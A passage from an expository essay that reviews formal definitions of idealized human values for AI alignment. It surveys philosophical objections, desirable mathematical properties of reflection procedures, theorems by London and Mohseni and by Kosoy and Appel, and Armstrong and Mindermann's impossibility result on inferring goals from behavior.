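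Formal definitions of idealized values lack two advantages that P had. Computer scientists could compare P with thousands of algorithms that people ran. And although P counts an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps as efficient, this harms nobody, because a programmer can see that the algorithm is slow and not use it. An AI that maximizes a utility function U, by contrast, searches for the outcomes that U ranks highest, so it tends to find outcomes where U differs from people's values. A definition could match people's values on every ordinary outcome and still be disastrous, however fruitful it was, because it overrated one strange outcome.

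### The missing answer key

There is a simple argument that nobody can check whether a definition of idealized values is adequate:

1. The right output of a definition of Fred's idealized values is whatever Fred would conclude after ideal reflection.
2. Neither Fred nor anyone else has reflected ideally.
3. Nobody has another way to find out what he would conclude.
4. To check whether a definition is adequate, one must compare its output with the right output.

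If all four premises are true, adequacy can't be checked. Since nobody can run the definitions either, both sides of the comparison are missing.

Few other subjects have this problem. In the discussion of Muehlhauser and Williamson's paper, Yudkowsky pointed out that chess has a computable test for a won position, so a search through all possible continuations defines a perfect move. A watch can also be checked against a standard. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) discusses an example from the philosopher David Enoch, who notes that cleaning a watch makes sense because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, any reading would be right and there would be no such reason to clean it. Likewise, if Fred's reflection makes things valuable for him instead of detecting their value, it is unclear what would make one way of reflecting better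 than another.

Sobel replies with an analogy to ice cream tasting. To find out which flavor someone likes best, experts have the taster cleanse their palate, and vary the order of the flavors. They can do this without any view about which flavor the taster should prefer, because each precaution gives the taster a more accurate impression of the options. Sobel thinks the same reasoning justifies consulting Fred's informed desires in place of his actual ones. This defense works well for the part of CEV about knowing more, but it doesn't obviously work for the part about being "more the people we wished we were", because that part changes the person whose desires are consulted.

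The fourth premise of the argument is also too strong. Computer scientists never had a complete list of the problems people can solve in practice. They had clear cases, and idealized values have some too. Muehlhauser and Williamson describe someone who wants to drink from a glass that seems to hold water but holds bleach. A definition that recommends drinking the bleach is wrong. But almost every proposal handles such cases correctly, and the proposals are most likely to differ about the distant future, where nobody has clear cases.

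A definition can also be checked against known ways that reflection goes wrong. Yudkowsky remarked that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, which is no reason to give him any. A definition that defers to the addicted version's judgment fails, whatever the right values are. But this check works only if people can recognize corruption, and they may not be able to when the change is subtler than addiction.

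Some checks require no knowledge of values, because a definition can conflict with itself. One researcher proposed measuring how well a goal explains an agent's behavior by the fraction of the available value that the agent fails to obtain. If the best action is worth 10 and the agent chooses one worth 8, the shortfall is 20%. Adding 90 to every value leaves the preferences unchanged, but the shortfall becomes 2 out of 100, or 2%. A reader pointed this out and the researcher agreed. Ku's definition has the same kind of problem, since its answer depends on how one divides the world into outcomes.

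The third premise may not hold forever. A commenter on *Against Utilitarianism*, which discusses Sobel's objections to informed desires, suggested explaining why information changes what people want, perhaps through their responses to things like fun, intimacy and autonomy. A good enough explanation would make imaginary advisors unnecessary. It would also predict the results of reflection that nobody has carried out, and those predictions could serve as a partial answer key. No theory of human motivation is good enough yet to do this.

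### Objections to ideal advisors

The most fully developed counterexamples come from moral philosophy and predate CEV. According to full-information theories, what is good for Fred is what he would want if he fully understood what each of his options would be like. Some philosophers ask instead what the informed Fred would advise the actual Fred to do, because the informed Fred already knows when every film starts and has no wish to look it up, while the actual Fred may need to. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and Williamson asked whether four of Sobel's objections also defeat CEV for a single person.

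One objection is that Fred changes over time, so a fully informed Fred at thirty may give different advice from a fully informed Fred at sixty. Choosing one age looks arbitrary, combining advice from different ages requires a rule, and assuming that the advice agrees requires an argument.

Two more objections concern experience. Sobel held that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. For example, someone who has kissed many people can no longer experience a first kiss the way someone who had never kissed anyone would. To compare all of Fred's possible lives, an advisor might have to live each one, forget it, live the next, and finally recover all the memories at once. Sobel argued that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, and that the process might drive the advisor insane.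 Requiring the advisor to stay sane may not help, because anyone who could do so might be too unlike Fred to speak for him.

The last of the four is that an advisor accustomed to near perfection might see Fred's life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury and conclude that Fred would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati raised two further objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. First, an advisor who fully understands Fred's options may need feelings that Fred lacks. The advisor must empathize with Fred's friends to grasp how much he hurts them by listing their faults, but Fred, lacking empathy, may not care what such an advisor wants for him. Second, an advisor able to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness might have to be so changeable that it had no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin answers that Rosati has shown only that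 such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know, and that she might accept a theory limited to what Fred is capable of knowing.

These objections apply most strongly to CEV and Ku's definition because both rely on improved versions of the person. Christiano's formalization and QACI start with an ordinary person who knows only what a person can learn, which is close to the limit Norlin suggests. The objections apply again if that person decides to become something much greater. PreDCA avoids most of the objections by not improving Fred's values at all, but that makes it a poor match for the informal idea. It might treat his hatred of Steve as one of his values.

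Muehlhauser and Williamson answer by replacing the single advisor with a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. The procedure simulates many versions of Fred, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and some of them vote and trade on what he should do. This procedure can combine the versions without requiring anyone to live several lives and forget them. They concede that the "better off dead" objection plausibly still applies, and that members may misjudge lives they have not led. If most of Fred's possible lives would drive him insane, a randomly chosen parliament would be mostly insane too. A commenter asked why voting should settle conflicts within one person when few people accept it as a final way to settle conflicts between people. Another suggested that the members might prolong their debate indefinitely to go on existing.

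Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that dealing with many voices had been on CEV's to-do list from the start, and he called the parliament the best model yet offered. He traced the "better off dead" objection to people's habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, with losses counting about 2 to 2.5 times as much as gains. These judgments are already inconsistent, so any procedure that extracts a consistent utility function from Fred must convert them into judgments of the outcomes themselves, which would probably remove the bias against his life. This is plausible, but it depends on extracting a consistent utility function from a messy human being, which Yudkowsky acknowledged is not trivial.

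The objections thus supplied a candidate for one of CEV's missing parts, but that part needed its own specification, including rules for choosing the members and counting their votes. Ku's 2019 definition comes closer because it includes rules for weighting and merging a person's possible continuations. It resembles an answer to the problem of many voices, though Sobel's objection may not have prompted it.

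### Reflection that goes wrong from the inside

Armstrong worried that reflection could fail while seeming to succeed. The people reflecting might become twisted in ways nobody foresaw or give in to social pressure from one another. They might also choose a "siren world", a future that looks wonderful to anyone inspecting it but is terrible.

He concluded from this that the procedure's output does not define Fred's values. If it did, nothing the procedure produced could count as a failure, yet people can already discuss these failures and suggest precautions against them. Anyone who worries about failure must therefore have some other standard in mind, and the procedure is at best a way of finding out what that standard requires.

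Armstrong's objection was aimed at indirect normativity in the style of Christiano's formalization, but QACI is open to it too. A commenter replied that the people inside the procedure can have the same worries, and that they could prevent any failure we can foresee by quarantining part of the process and watching it from outside. Armstrong answered that he had thought of some of the problems himself, but did not trust other idealized people to think of them, or to do so before they had altered themselves. Including many different people would make it more likely that somebody noticed the problems, but also that there would be trouble among them.

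Another commenter thought it might be enough for the people inside to know a core set of considerations from the start. This would be a small change, since Christiano's simulated environment could include a list of warnings, but he did not change his 2012 text. Armstrong's own 2019 agenda seems to be the clearest example of a proposal shaped by this kind of worry, since it starts from Fred's present preferences and uses only questions too brief to change his mind.

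### Who chooses the improvements

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had long treated some version of idealized values as his best guess about what people should value, but he came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light moving among tiny mirrors. This larger self cannot explain the appeal to the present Carlsmith, who could have a world of happy puppies instead. The larger self may have seen something precious, or it may have become an alien whose preferences have no authority over him. A definition based on what people would want with full information must adopt the larger self's preference, and no clear case shows whether it should.

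Carlsmith considers several ways to decide which improvements count. Full information alone does not settle how to resolve conflicts between desires, and reading the same books in a different order might lead to different values. If Fred's present attitudes decide, nothing can correct a mistake in them. Asking what an idealized Fred would choose is circular. Requiring only that the resulting person approve of the procedure is too weak, because someone brainwashed into wanting nothing but paperclips can sincerely approve of the brainwashing.

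The point about self-approval weakens Yudkowsky's hope that a rough starting procedure could replace itself with the one people would prefer. A bad starting procedure could also replace itself, ending in a procedure endorsed by everyone it had produced. Ku's definition relies partly on people's present attitudes, because it uses Fred's own standards for forming values to assess each continuation of him. Christiano's formalization and QACI require limits that seem arbitrary. For example, it is unclear why ten copies of Fred should think for a thousand years rather than a hundred copies for a billion.

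None of the proposed definitions seems to have been revised in response. Carlsmith allows that most reasonable procedures may agree on some things, such as that Fred should not devote his life to eating bricks, and that this may be good enough in practice. He ends up treating idealized selves as advisors whom a person can choose to follow or ignore. If he is right, the informal idea may not contain a single answer for a definition to capture. A commenter on Muehlhauser and Williamson's paper compared this to heaps of sand, where a theory that classified every pile exactly as a heap or not would deserve suspicion because the concept is vague. An exact definition of idealized values might still be useful, but some of its precision would come from the designer's choices rather than from the informal idea.

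### What it means to survive criticism

Objections to adequacy are rarely as decisive as the comment that refuted Kosoy's conjecture. Sobel called full-information theories unworkable in 1994, but in 2009 still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible available, even though serious criticisms remained unanswered. A proposal can therefore survive because the objections to it are weak or because its supporters tolerate strong ones.

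Objections can also take a long time to appear. The idea behind full-information theories goes back at least to Sidgwick in 1874, and its later defenders included Rawls, Harsanyi and Railton. The main articles arguing that nobody could have the required information, by Sobel, Rosati, David Velleman and Don Loeb, appeared between 1988 and 1995. This flaw went without a thorough examination for over a century despite the theory's many able readers, so a few years without objections are weak evidence that a proposal with only a handful of readers is sound.

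The public record of objections may also be incomplete. A contributor to the forum LessWrong announced an objection to Christiano's approach that Christiano agreed was serious. The contributor did not describe it because it involved a kind of thought experiment that the forum prohibited, and suggested that somebody might have found it earlier if more people had understood such thought experiments.

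A simple calculation shows how much the number of searchers matters. Suppose a proposal has an 80% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and that anyone who searches seriously has a 10% chance of finding it if it exists. After three independent searches that find nothing, the probability of a flaw is

0.8 × 0.9³ / (0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2) ≈ 0.74,

which is hardly better than before. After thirty such searches it is about 0.14. These numbers are invented, but for most of the proposals the number of serious searches is probably much closer to three than to thirty. The searches are not fully independent either, because people who have read the same few essays tend to look for flaws in the same places.

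## Proven properties

A person can prove that a procedure always reaches a single answer without running it or knowing what the answer should be. Proof therefore avoids the lack of known correct answers that makes adequacy so hard to check. A proof's correctness also doesn't depend on how many people read it. Its value depends on which property it establishes and which assumptions it requires.

### Five properties worth proving

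Let v stand for a person's present values, T(v) for those values after one round of reflection, and I(v) for the values that the whole procedure finally reaches. The distance d(v, v′) measures how far two sets of values differ. The objections to existing proposals suggest five properties that an idealization procedure should have:

1. An output exists. For every v, the sequence v, T(v), T(T(v)), … settles down to a limit, I(v).
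2. The output is unique. I(v) = I(v′) for all starting points v and v′.
3. The order of reflection does not matter. If F(v) and G(v) are a person's values after hearing two different arguments, then F(G(v)) = G(F(v)).
4. The idealized judge endorses the procedure. If r(S; v) is how highly a judge with values v rates a procedure S, then r(I; I(v)) ≥ r(S; I(v)) for every alternative S.
5. Small errors in the input cause small errors in the output. For some modest constant K, d(I(v), I(v′)) ≤ K · d(v, v′).

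Definiteness implies a weaker kind of uniqueness, because a function gives each input one output. The stronger kind in the list is clearly desirable when v and v′ are Fred on Monday and Fred on Tuesday, but it is less clear that Fred and his sister should end up with the same values.

The last property matters because nobody can measure Fred's values exactly. Suppose the procedure produces a utility function that is wrong by at most ε for every outcome. If an AI maximizes that function, the outcome it picks is worse than the best one by at most 2ε under the correct function, because the AI may overrate its pick by up to ε and underrate the best outcome by up to ε. This bound does not hold if the function is nearly right for ordinary outcomes but badly wrong for a single strange one.

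### Reflection on a single number

Suppose that Fred's values consist of one number w between 0 and 1, the weight he gives to liberty as against comfort, and that one round of reflection is

T(w) = 0.5w + 0.3

If Fred starts at 0, his weight rises to 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and on towards 0.6. If he starts at 1, it falls to 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and also approaches 0.6. Each round halves the distance to 0.6, so after ten rounds he is within 0.001 of it wherever he started. An output exists and is unique, and errors in measuring his starting weight do not affect it.

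Now suppose that reflection works differently:

T(w) = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

This rule squares the odds w/(1 − w) in every round, so it strengthens whichever preference Fred already has. After seven rounds, a starting weight of 0.49 falls below 0.01, and one of 0.51 rises above 0.99. Every starting weight still leads to an output, but different starting weights can lead to different outputs. An error of 0.02 in measuring Fred's weight can therefore determine whether he ends up caring only about comfort or only about liberty.

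Order can matter even when each step converges if repeated by itself. Suppose that a book in praise of liberty changes Fred's weight w to 0.5w + 0.3, while a book in praise of comfort changes it to 0.5w. Rereading only the liberty book moves w toward 0.6, and rereading only the comfort book moves it toward 0. If he alternates between the books, w ends up swinging between 0.4 after the liberty book and 0.2 after the comfort book.

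A proof of uniqueness for T(w) = 0.5w + 0.3 would show that the result doesn't depend on when the procedure starts or how precisely we measure Fred's present values, but it would not show that 0.6 is the right result. That number comes entirely from the constants in the rule. If the correct constant were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the result should have been 0.5. A small error in the model of how Fred reflects can therefore make the result wrong.

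The rule T(w) = 1 is even worse. It sends everyone to 1 in one round, whatever they valued before. Its output exists, is unique and does not depend on measurement errors. Repeating it in any order changes nothing, and people who end at 1 may well endorse whatever brought them there. Successful brainwashing can therefore have all five properties, so they are not enough to justify trusting a procedure, although their absence is a reason to distrust it.

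### Whether reflection pays

The most substantial theorem about reflecting on one's values is in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025). It proves that, under stated assumptions, people who are unsure of their values should expect to gain by refining them before acting. London and Mohseni modeled it on I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that, under broad conditions, free information about the world cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. Good assumed that the agent's values were already settled.

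London and Mohseni work in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, a version of decision theory that treats acts, states of the world and outcomes all as propositions. This lets them divide any act into more specific ones. Suppose Fred is thinking of moving to the coast. He gives this act, A, a utility of 6, more than any alternative. Refining A means splitting it into acts he had not distinguished, such as moving to a fishing village and moving to a resort. By reflecting, he will learn their utilities, u₁ and u₂, and the probability q that an unrefined decision to move to the coast would have meant moving to the village. Before he reflects, he has only probabilities for what these three values will turn out to be.

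Their main assumption, the refinement reflection principle, is

U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

where U₀ is Fred's present utility function and E is the average over everything he might find. Fred's present rating of the coast must equal the rating he expects to give it after reflection. If he expected to think better of it, he should think better of it already. They also assume that Fred sees some chance that u₁ and u₂ differ, and that q is never exactly 0 or 1. It follows that

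E[V₁] > V₀

where V₀ is the utility of his best act before refinement and V₁ that of his best act afterwards.

The proof uses the fact that the larger of two different numbers exceeds a weighted average of them. Before refinement Fred can choose only the average, and afterwards he can choose the larger. If q is one half and he expects one place to turn out to be worth 9 and the other 3, without knowing which, the average is 6. After reflection he will move to the place worth 9, so his expected gain is 3.

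Real reflection takes time, so London and Mohseni add a stopping rule for cases where each round subtracts a fixed amount of value and the expected gains shrink towards zero. Fred should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as that amount. If the expected gains are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, and each round subtracts 1, he should stop after two rounds with an expected net gain of 2.5.

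The paper also extends the argument to conflicts between people. In its example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it, the arborist for the seeds and the baker for the rind. If they treat the orange as one thing to divide, each can expect half. Once they work out which part each values, both can have everything they want, and their payoffs double.

One theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If a player refines an act, the total payoff in the best equilibrium rises above zero on average, provided the players think their gains and losses might not cancel exactly. The proof also assumes, though the theorem doesn't state it, that the changes to the players' payoffs are not negatively correlated and that the two refined acts are interchangeable beforehand. The result does not apply to chess, because its rules keep one player's gain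 equal to the other's loss.

Another theorem, about Nash bargaining, is false as stated. In Nash bargaining, the parties choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. London and Mohseni claim that both parties should expect strictly more after refinement, but their proof relies on the claim that neither party's payoff can fall when more agreements become possible. In some cases, one party's payoff does fall.

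Suppose the prize has two parts, and that a fraction x of either part is worth

v(x) = x + 0.04(1 − (2x − 1)¹⁰)

to someone who cares only about that part. Before refinement the parties split everything equally, and each gets 0.54. Refinement then reveals that one party, whom we can call Ann, cares only about one of the parts, with each part equally likely. Bob gives that part a weight of 0.6 and the other part 0.4. This meets every stated assumption. Bob now gets all of the part Ann doesn't want but only about 18% of the part they both want. Ann's payoff rises to 0.86, while Bob's falls to 0.53.

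The theorem still holds for cases like this one, where both parts have the same v, if we assume that Ann and Bob were equally likely to end up in either position. The new agreement has a larger product of payoffs than the equal split, and the average of two numbers is never less than the square root of their product. The average payoff, which is what each of them can expect, therefore rises. The lesson of the orange still applies, but to people who do not yet know which side of the bargain they will be on.

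These results support a premise shared by most of the proposals, that values after reflection make a better goal than values before it. They do not establish any of the five properties for any proposal. London and Mohseni start with an unbounded agent who has already considered every possible refinement and has a utility for each. This assumes that a complete set of refined values exists, which a defender of CEV would also need to prove.

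Their theorem also does not distinguish learning what one values from acquiring new values at random. Suppose Fred really values the village and the resort equally, at 6 each, and a drug will make him rate one of them, chosen at random, at 9 and the other at 3. His expected rating of each is still 6, so both assumptions hold and the theorem implies a gain of 3, though by his original values he gains nothing. London and Mohseni intend their model for people who are specifying commitments they already hold, not for experiences that transform them. This restriction is reasonable, but it is not part of the mathematics, and telling the two cases apart is a large part of what an idealization procedure has to do.

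### A machine-checked theorem and its uses

Several proposals are supposed to produce a utility function, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives conditions under which one exists. It concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Suppose that a person can compare any two lotteries and that these preferences are transitive. Suppose also that they are continuous, so that a lottery ranked between a better and a worse one is also ranked between two mixtures of them. Finally, suppose they are independent, so that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never reverses the preference between them. Then there is a utility function u such that the person weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when

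Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x)

and u is unique except for its zero point and its scale.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalizes this theorem for finitely many outcomes in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. To find the utility of any other outcome, suppose a person can either have it for certain or gamble between the best and the worst. Its utility is the chance of the best outcome at which the person would be indifferent between the two options. For example, if Paris is the best holiday and a remote village is the worst, Rome has a utility of 0.7 for someone who is indifferent between Rome and a gamble with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village.

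The theorem explains why Ku's ranking of outcomes from best to worst was not enough and why ranking lotteries would help. It also explains why Armstrong had to choose a common scale. Preferences between lotteries determine a utility function only up to scale, so adding two such functions requires a further rule, which the theorem does not provide.

Li also claims that the formalization provides a rigorous foundation for AI alignment, including safety constraints and guarantees about learning from human preferences. The printed code does not support these claims. The safety constraint requires that, for any lottery with some chance of catastrophe, the AI considers some lottery at least as good. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so an AI that wanted catastrophe would satisfy the constraint.

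A second condition is meant to make the AI defer to people. According to Li's explanation, if people prefer p to everything they prefer q to, the AI should prefer p to q. The code swaps p and q, so if people consistently prefer q to p, it requires the AI to rate p at least as highly as q.

Li's guarantee about learning is that a model fitted to human comparisons will have complete and transitive preferences. Li states this in Lean as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The condition that the data must cover enough cases requires only one comparison. The axiom is also false as printed, because the code allows a model's preferences to be set separately from its utility function. For example, a model that can compare only the one pair of lotteries in its data meets every condition, but its preferences are incomplete. Anyone can use a false axiom to prove any statement in Lean.

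The function that should extract a person's utilities is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome. A comment in the code lists sample results for three companies' shares, starting with 0.85 for Apple, but the comment is unfinished.

None of these faults affects the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Lean checks that conclusions follow from definitions, but only a reader can check whether a definition called "safety constraint" is related to safety. Now that AI systems can prove theorems in large numbers, checking the definitions may take longer than proving the theorems.

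### Theorems about the proposals themselves

Nobody seems to have published a proof that any of the six proposals has any of the five properties. CEV doesn't define a function to prove anything about. Armstrong, Ku, and Leake and Persson described procedures but didn't prove theorems about the procedures' outputs.

Part of the existence claim for Christiano's formalization is easy to prove. Any finite record can be reproduced by some program, if only one that lists it, and program lengths are whole numbers, so a shortest such program exists. If programs tie for shortest, a tie-breaking rule could pick one. But the formalization also requires the simulated person to finish thinking and write down a utility function. Whether that happens depends on the person, and no theorem guarantees it.

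PreDCA has the most mathematics behind it. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, develops the theory it relies on and proves more than a dozen results. The theory's central object is the bridge transform, which takes a hypothesis about how physical events relate to the outputs of programs and determines which programs the universe is running. Suppose that a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if some program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The state of the lamp then carries information about the program, and the more the two probabilities differ, the stronger the evidence that the program is running. Here they differ by 0.7, and one of the theorems implies that the program has at most a 0.3 probability of not running.

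Kosoy and Appel proved that the bridge transform exists for every hypothesis. They also proved that applying it a second time adds nothing, and that learning a mathematical fact before or after applying it makes essentially no difference. If all the sets are finite, small changes in the hypothesis cause small changes in the result. These theorems are about which programs are running, not what anyone values, though they closely resemble the ones wanted for an idealization procedure. PreDCA uses the theory to find the people whose values it should follow, but no theorem covers its later steps, which classify those people and combine their utility functions.

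Kosoy's argument that PreDCA could withstand hostile simulations is also informal, although Kosoy hoped to turn it into a theorem. In a comment a year after the theory appeared, Kosoy reported little progress on its open problems and said they had worked mostly on how fast infra-Bayesian agents learn in a simpler setting. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a later paper in this tradition, is also about how agents learn rather than about idealizing anyone's values.

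The most informative result for idealized values may be what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, a result they did not want. They showed that an agent reasoning according to the theory must in effect treat an outcome as no worse when more programs run. This is because a closer look at the world might always reveal more programs running, so the theory can establish that a program is definitely running but never that it is definitely not.

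Suppose an agent cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Under the theory, having both must be at least as good as having either one, and having neither must be the worst case. If the red room is a torture chamber, most people would rather have neither. The theory cannot represent that preference, which is a serious drawback in a tool for inferring people's values. Kosoy and Appel replied that an AI using the theory would probably go wrong mainly when it had to choose between the destruction of everything and something even worse, by which point things would already have gone terribly wrong. Kosoy later called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and said that every known solution required accepting something strange.

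Proof can produce this kind of progress in a subject without experiments. The same defect could go unnoticed for decades in a vaguer theory.

### Correct theorems that settle nothing

It is easy to prove that idealized values exist and are unique if one may choose the assumptions. Suppose that every round of reflection shrinks every difference in values by at least a fixed proportion, so that

d(T(v), T(v′)) ≤ k · d(v, v′), with k < 1

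If reflection brings people closer together, then under mild technical conditions Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one end point, which everyone reaches. The theorem is not in dispute. Nearly all the disagreement is about the assumption, which anyone who suspects that reflection drives people apart will reject.

Testing the assumption on a few people could also mislead. Under the rule that squares the odds, two people with weights of 0.85 and 0.95 move to about 0.97 and 0.997 after one round, so their difference shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.03. An observer who saw only this pair might wrongly conclude that reflection brings everyone together. Two people who start at 0.49 and 0.51 move apart under the same rule and end at opposite extremes.

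London and Mohseni's result about dilemmas comes close to assuming its conclusion. Suppose honesty favors Fred telling a friend that his novel is bad, and compassion favors keeping quiet. Refinement might reveal a way of telling him that is better on both counts, so Fred doesn't have to decide how much honesty is worth in units of compassion. London and Mohseni prove that this happens with positive probability, but their main assumption is that Fred's expectations give weight to a range of cases in which such an act turns up. Their theorem about the value of refinement is more informative, because neither of its main assumptions refers to a gain.

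The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is better still. Each of its axioms concerns only a few lotteries at a time, so researchers can test it on real choices. For example, the economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people violate the independence axiom. Someone who doubts that a single utility function could describe all of a person's choices might accept each axiom separately and be surprised that together they imply such a function.

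A small theorem of this more useful kind connects two of the five properties. Suppose that the order of arguments never matters, and that rereading the liberty book leads everyone to a single resting point v\*. Let F be the effect of the liberty book and G the effect of any other book. Then

F(G(v\*)) = G(F(v\*)) = G(v\*)

so G(v\*) is also a resting point of the liberty book. There is only one, so G(v\*) = v\*, and no other book can move a person who has reached v\*. Books that lead to different resting points, as the liberty and comfort books do, therefore cannot satisfy order independence. Good arguments on opposite sides of a question presumably do pull people in different directions. It is probably too much to ask that the order of single arguments never matter, and more reasonable to ask that it stop mattering once a person has heard and reconsidered them all.

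## Impossibility theorems

The argument about Fred's books was a small impossibility theorem. It proved that books cannot both lead readers to different resting points and have the same effect whatever order they are read in. A result like this applies to every possible definition, including those nobody has written, so it can be useful in a field where nobody can run the existing definitions.

An impossibility theorem counts as progress if it meets three conditions. It must rule out something people hoped for, because ruling out something nobody wanted saves no work. It must show which assumption to drop, so that researchers know where to look next. And later proposals must either drop that assumption or include a reason for keeping it.

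### Reading goals from behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone does not separate people's goals from their mistakes. Many researchers had hoped that an AI could learn what people value by watching them. The usual methods assume that people pursue their goals well, apart from random slips. Because people's mistakes are often systematic, an AI using these methods will take a repeated mistake for a preference. The obvious remedy is to infer goals and mistakes together, which the theorem shows requires more than observed behavior.

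Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. The AI sees only the resulting behavior, π = p(R). To make the AI's task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows what the person would do in every situation.

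Suppose that Fred chooses fruit when he orders dessert in the morning, but takes cake when the dessert trolley is in front of him. At least four accounts fit:

| Account of Fred | Rewards in the morning (fruit, cake) | Rewards at the trolley (fruit, cake) | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with goal R | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the higher reward |
| Anti-rational, with goal −R | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the lower reward |
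| No goal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows a fixed habit |
| Weak-willed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the higher reward unless he can see cake |

The accounts all predict the same behavior from Fred, so watching him longer cannot show which one is right. But they differ on how an AI should help him. On the first account, it should let him have what he picks, and on the second, it should swap his desserts. On the third, nothing it does matters to him, and on the fourth, it should keep the trolley out of sight. Most people would choose the fourth account, but nothing in Fred's behavior favors it.

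The general proof is that, for any behavior and any reward function, some planner ignores the reward function and produces the behavior. Observing behavior therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add an earlier result about how much an AI can lose through this ignorance. Whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. For example, if one of two buttons is worth 1 and the other 0, and the AI has no idea which, the best it can guarantee is an average loss of half a point, by tossing a coin.

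### Why the simplest account does not help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the simplest account of Fred takes a million bits. Running its planner on its reward function yields his behavior. A short extra program can then build the rational account from this behavior by awarding 1 for whatever Fred does and 0 for everything else. If the extra program takes 200 bits, the rational account takes at most 1,000,200 bits. Similar short programs produce the anti-rational account and the account with no goal.

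Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function takes only a few more bits, so any account of Fred is about as simple as its opposite. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the first three accounts in the table but would admit mixtures of them that are just as bad.

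The argument has a gap, because accounts that are "about as simple" can still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit halves an account's probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less probable. To show that simplicity favors a bad account, Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible account to be considerably longer than the bad ones, which they conjecture. They argue that a sensible account must specify the strength of every bias. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, so a sensible account contains judgments that the behavior doesn't determine.

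This is plausible but not conclusive, because a complicated account might be the shortest way to generate complicated behavior. Similar reasoning would seem to show that simplicity can't identify the laws of physics, since one could list everything that happens and call the list a law. But wrongly separating laws from starting conditions does little harm to a physicist who only wants predictions, whereas an AI that wrongly separates Fred's goals from his mistakes may work against him.

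### Two ways out

One way around this problem is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about goals or rationality that cannot be inferred from observation alone. People must already share some of them, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. In Fred's case, one such assumption might be that a choice he makes in advance reveals more about his values than one he makes in front of a cake.

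Another way to infer someone's values is to look inside the brain. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money, or she may want to charm him by letting him win. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, yet both can explain the call. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants to charm Bob. Someone who could read the procedure could distinguish the two goals, but only by knowing which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner. This is the symbol grounding problem, which Armstrong's 2019 agenda also left open.

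That agenda uses both ways around the impossibility. It identifies partial preferences in a person's mental models and adds assumptions about how to weigh and combine them. Ku's definition also uses both, since it matches a decision algorithm to the brain's internal states and favors algorithms that pursue their own goals effectively. The second criterion counts against the anti-rational Fred, who pursues his goals as badly as possible.

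PreDCA relies mainly on the assumption that the agent is competent. Its measure g is zero for the anti-rational account, because every random policy does at least as well by −R as Fred does. It is also zero for the account with no goal, because all policies tie. The rational account is harder to exclude. It rewards doing exactly what Fred does, and a reader of Kosoy's proposal worried about the same sort of utility function, so that worry is an instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Christiano's formalization and QACI avoid inferring values from behavior by having a person write the answer, which assumes that what people write after careful thought takes precedence over what they do.

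This theorem is the best example of a useful negative result in the field. It ruled out a common hope and identified what was missing, which Armstrong's later work tried to supply. Its influence on the other proposals is less clear, and Christiano's came five years before it.

### Combining people who disagree

Suppose we somehow knew everyone's idealized values. Fred, his sister and Steve have finished reflecting, and they rank three futures: keeping the Earth as a garden, spreading to the stars, and living in a simulation.

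- Fred: garden, stars, simulation
- His sister: stars, simulation, garden
- Steve: simulation, garden, stars

Two of the three people prefer the garden to the stars, two prefer the stars to the simulation, and two prefer the simulation to the garden. The majority preference is therefore cyclic, although each person's preferences are consistent. No utility function can represent this cycle, because it would have to assign the garden a higher number than itself.

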